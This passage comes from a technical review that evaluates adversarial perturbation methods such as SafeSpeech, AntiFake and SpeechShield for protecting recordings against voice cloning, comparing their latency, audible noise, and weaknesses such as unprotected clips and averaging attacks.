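In SafeSpeech's live-playback test, the system collected about five seconds of speech, denoised it, evened out the volume, and then computed the perturbation. Averaged over ten runs, the computation took 10.606 seconds and sending the result between devices took 0.369 seconds. The whole process, from receiving the audio to completing playback, took 13.898 seconds.

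The protection that Zhang and colleagues call real-time starts after about 16 seconds, which includes the initial five seconds and the time spent computing and sending. An attacker in the room can record those 16 seconds clean, which is more than enough for zero-shot cloning. An attacker who wants minutes of speech for fine-tuning would gain much less. A speaker could avoid the gap by preparing a perturbation from an older recording and playing it from the start.

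The models also ranked differently in the room test than in the test on files. With the perturbation at 40 dBA, only F5-TTS still cloned the volunteer, although it had the lowest similarity when the prompt was a protected file. FishSpeech failed to clone the voice at that volume, and its similarity at 50 dBA was 0.215. How well the protection works on files therefore doesn't show which models it will stop when played in a room.

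Zhang and colleagues compare their 14-second lead time with "about 300 seconds" for VSMask. That figure can't be VSMask's delay during live speech, because VSMask trains its network in advance. Pal and colleagues also list VSMask as a real-time method. Zhang and colleagues note that VSMask's code isn't public, so they probably didn't time it themselves.

The 300 seconds might be the time needed to prepare VSMask for a new speaker, or it might refer to a slower method. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier system that takes 300 seconds to protect a 15-second clip, apparently by running a search on each recording. Either way, the comparison doesn't show that SafeSpeech responds faster in a live conversation.

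### What listeners hear

For speech with a root-mean-square amplitude of 0.1, a perturbation whose magnitude equals the full radius ε of 8/255, or 0.031, at every sample gives a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of about 10 dB. Random noise drawn uniformly from −ε to ε has a third of that power, ε²/3, so its SNR is about 15 dB.

Without the perceptual penalty, SafeSpeech has a signal-to-noise ratio of 16.0 dB, only about 1 dB better than plain random noise within the same radius would give for speech at this level. With the penalty, the ratio is 17.8 dB, and the perturbation's amplitude is still about an eighth of the speech's.

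An average SNR also doesn't show how loud the noise is in pauses. If the background in a quiet pause has an amplitude of 0.001 and the random noise has an amplitude of 0.018, the noise is 25 dB louder than the background. Speech may mask some of the noise, but almost nothing masks it when the speaker stops.

Listeners did notice a difference. Zhang and colleagues asked 80 participants to rate how natural SafeSpeech's recordings sounded, and the average was 3.19 out of 5. On their scale, a 3 means that the audio has noise and delays but people can understand it, and a 4 means that it has minimal noise. They conclude that most participants found the recordings natural or the perturbation acceptable. It is fair to describe a 3.19 as "acceptable", but not as "imperceptible", the word used in the paper's abstract.

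The protection preserved speakers' voices better than sound quality. Zhang and colleagues report that 98.3% of participants thought the protected and original recordings came from the same speaker. This matters to anyone publishing a podcast or a speech, because their audience should still recognise them.

For a wider comparison, Zhang and colleagues estimated naturalness with UTMOSv2, a network trained to predict listeners' ratings. The table lists those scores with the WER and SIM of clones from five models fine-tuned on LibriTTS recordings. The WER and SIM for SafeSpeech come from Liu and colleagues, who tested it with the perceptual penalty.

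| Method | Predicted naturalness of protected recordings | Average WER / SIM of clones |
|---|---|---|
| AttackVC | 4.29 | 34.3% / 0.48 |
| AdvPoison | 3.34 | 53.2% / 0.33 |
| SafeSpeech | 3.02 | 80.0% / 0.24 |
| AntiFake | 2.82 | 62.5% / 0.20 |
| SEP | 2.57 | 56.8% / 0.28 |
| Patch-To-All | 2.52 | 59.6% / 0.23 |

Recordings protected with AttackVC sound by far the best, but they get little protection. SafeSpeech garbles clones the most, and its real advantage over AntiFake is that it makes the cloned speech unusable. SafeSpeech recordings also sound slightly better than AntiFake's, while AntiFake disguises the voice slightly better, but the differences of 0.20 in naturalness and 0.04 in similarity are too small to choose between the two.

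The table also shows that the perceptual penalty weakens SafeSpeech's protection. Without it, clones averaged a WER of 89.0% and a SIM of 0.15 in the tests by Liu and colleagues. Most of the loss came from StyleTTS 2, where adding the penalty reduced the WER from 55.2% to 25.8% and raised the SIM from 0.13 to 0.37. That WER is close to the 23.5% that Zhang and colleagues measured for clones from clean recordings. The penalty makes the added noise quieter, but the noise may then do almost nothing to make StyleTTS 2's clones less intelligible.

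SpeechShield protects more strongly but sounds worse. Liu and colleagues varied its perturbation limit, which applies to the compressed representation instead of the waveform. At the lowest setting, the recordings had a predicted naturalness of 2.52, lower than recordings with random noise added, and BERT-VITS2 clones had a WER of 76.9% and a SIM of 0.24. At the highest, naturalness fell to 1.69, while the clones' WER rose to 103.0% and their SIM fell to 0.02.

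Silence-the-Mimic shows that a more accurate model of hearing can reduce the noise considerably. When Xu protected recordings against GPT-SoVITS, the predicted overall quality was almost the same for Silence-the-Mimic (3.26) and AntiFake (3.25), but they scored 3.65 and 2.03 on a separate noisiness scale, where higher means less noise. These scores come from a different network from UTMOSv2, so they can't be compared with those in the table above. SafeSpeech could in principle adopt the same masking limit, but nobody has shown how much audible noise an unlearnable example needs.

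### How much speech the protection has to cover

Zero-shot cloning needs only one unprotected clip, so protection against it has to cover every recording the attacker can find, including old interviews and videos posted by friends. Fine-tuning usually needs minutes of speech, so a few unprotected seconds won't provide much of a training set. But an attacker who finds those seconds can switch to a zero-shot model with little loss of likeness. A defence that stops only fine-tuning is therefore of limited use to someone with even one unprotected clip online.

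Zero-shot attackers can also try many protected clips and keep the best clone, which they can recognise easily because the protected recordings still sound like the victim. Yu and colleagues report that AntiFake protects against more than 95% of attempts, even with unknown models. If exactly 5% of clones succeed and each clip's success is independent of the others, an attacker who tries 20 clips has a 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, chance of at least one good clone. The real chance is probably lower because failures on one speaker's clips are likely to share causes.

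Training-time protection is less vulnerable to one badly protected clip than zero-shot protection is. The model learns from all the recordings together, so one clip among a hundred has little influence on the result. The attacker could train on different subsets and compare the clones, but each attempt takes much longer than trying another zero-shot prompt.

One test by Liu and colleagues gives some idea of how much clean speech fine-tuning needs. They denoised the victim's protected recordings, added clean speech by other people of the same gender and labelled everything as one speaker. Even when clean clips made up half of the training set, WER stayed above 70% and similarity to the victim was around 0.15. This suggests that clean speech doesn't necessarily overcome SpeechShield's perturbation. But mixing several voices under one label could itself have worsened the results, and clean recordings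 of the victim wouldn't introduce that problem.

Most systems can protect only files that the speaker controls before publication. Liu and colleagues imagine a program running in the background on the speaker's device, which would also process calls and live streams before they leave the device. The program couldn't protect speech that somebody else records in a room. Live playback can protect that speech, but only where the speaker accepts audible noise.

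Platforms could protect more recordings than individual speakers can. Yu and colleagues suggest that either users or platforms could apply AntiFake before sharing speech publicly. A site that protected every upload would help people who have never heard of voice protection, but it would have to pay for the computing and persuade podcasters and musicians to accept the noise.

### Protection that can't be updated

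The protection on a published recording can't be updated when someone discovers a new attack, as security software can, because the attacker may already have a copy. It has to withstand every cloning model and denoiser that appears for as long as the voice is worth cloning.

Ning Zhang, one of AntiFake's developers, told WashU that he expected the general strategy to keep working, though the engineering "may need to shift". Updated protection would help future recordings, but those already online would keep the older version. Newer speech synthesis models have already caused problems for SafeSpeech, which did little to reduce the clarity of clones made with CosyVoice and Llasa.

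Using several surrogates could help against unknown models, but it would add more computation to SafeSpeech than it does to AntiFake, whose encoders are small compared with complete text-to-speech models. If SafeSpeech's processing time grew in proportion to the number of surrogates, four would take about 92 seconds for a five-second clip, and the defender would still be guessing about future models.

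A platform that kept the clean originals could replace its public files with newly protected ones. This would help against people who download them later, but anyone with an older copy would then have two versions of the same speech. Averaging them gives

x + (δ₁ + δ₂)/2

If the two perturbations are unrelated, their average has half the noise power of either one. Averaging four versions would cut the power to a quarter and so halve the amplitude. At half its usual radius, SafeSpeech no longer kept BERT-VITS2 clones below the similarity threshold. Perturbations computed for the same recording may resemble each other, and averaging would then remove less. Still, an attacker who has kept every version could use each new one to weaken the protection of the earlier ones.
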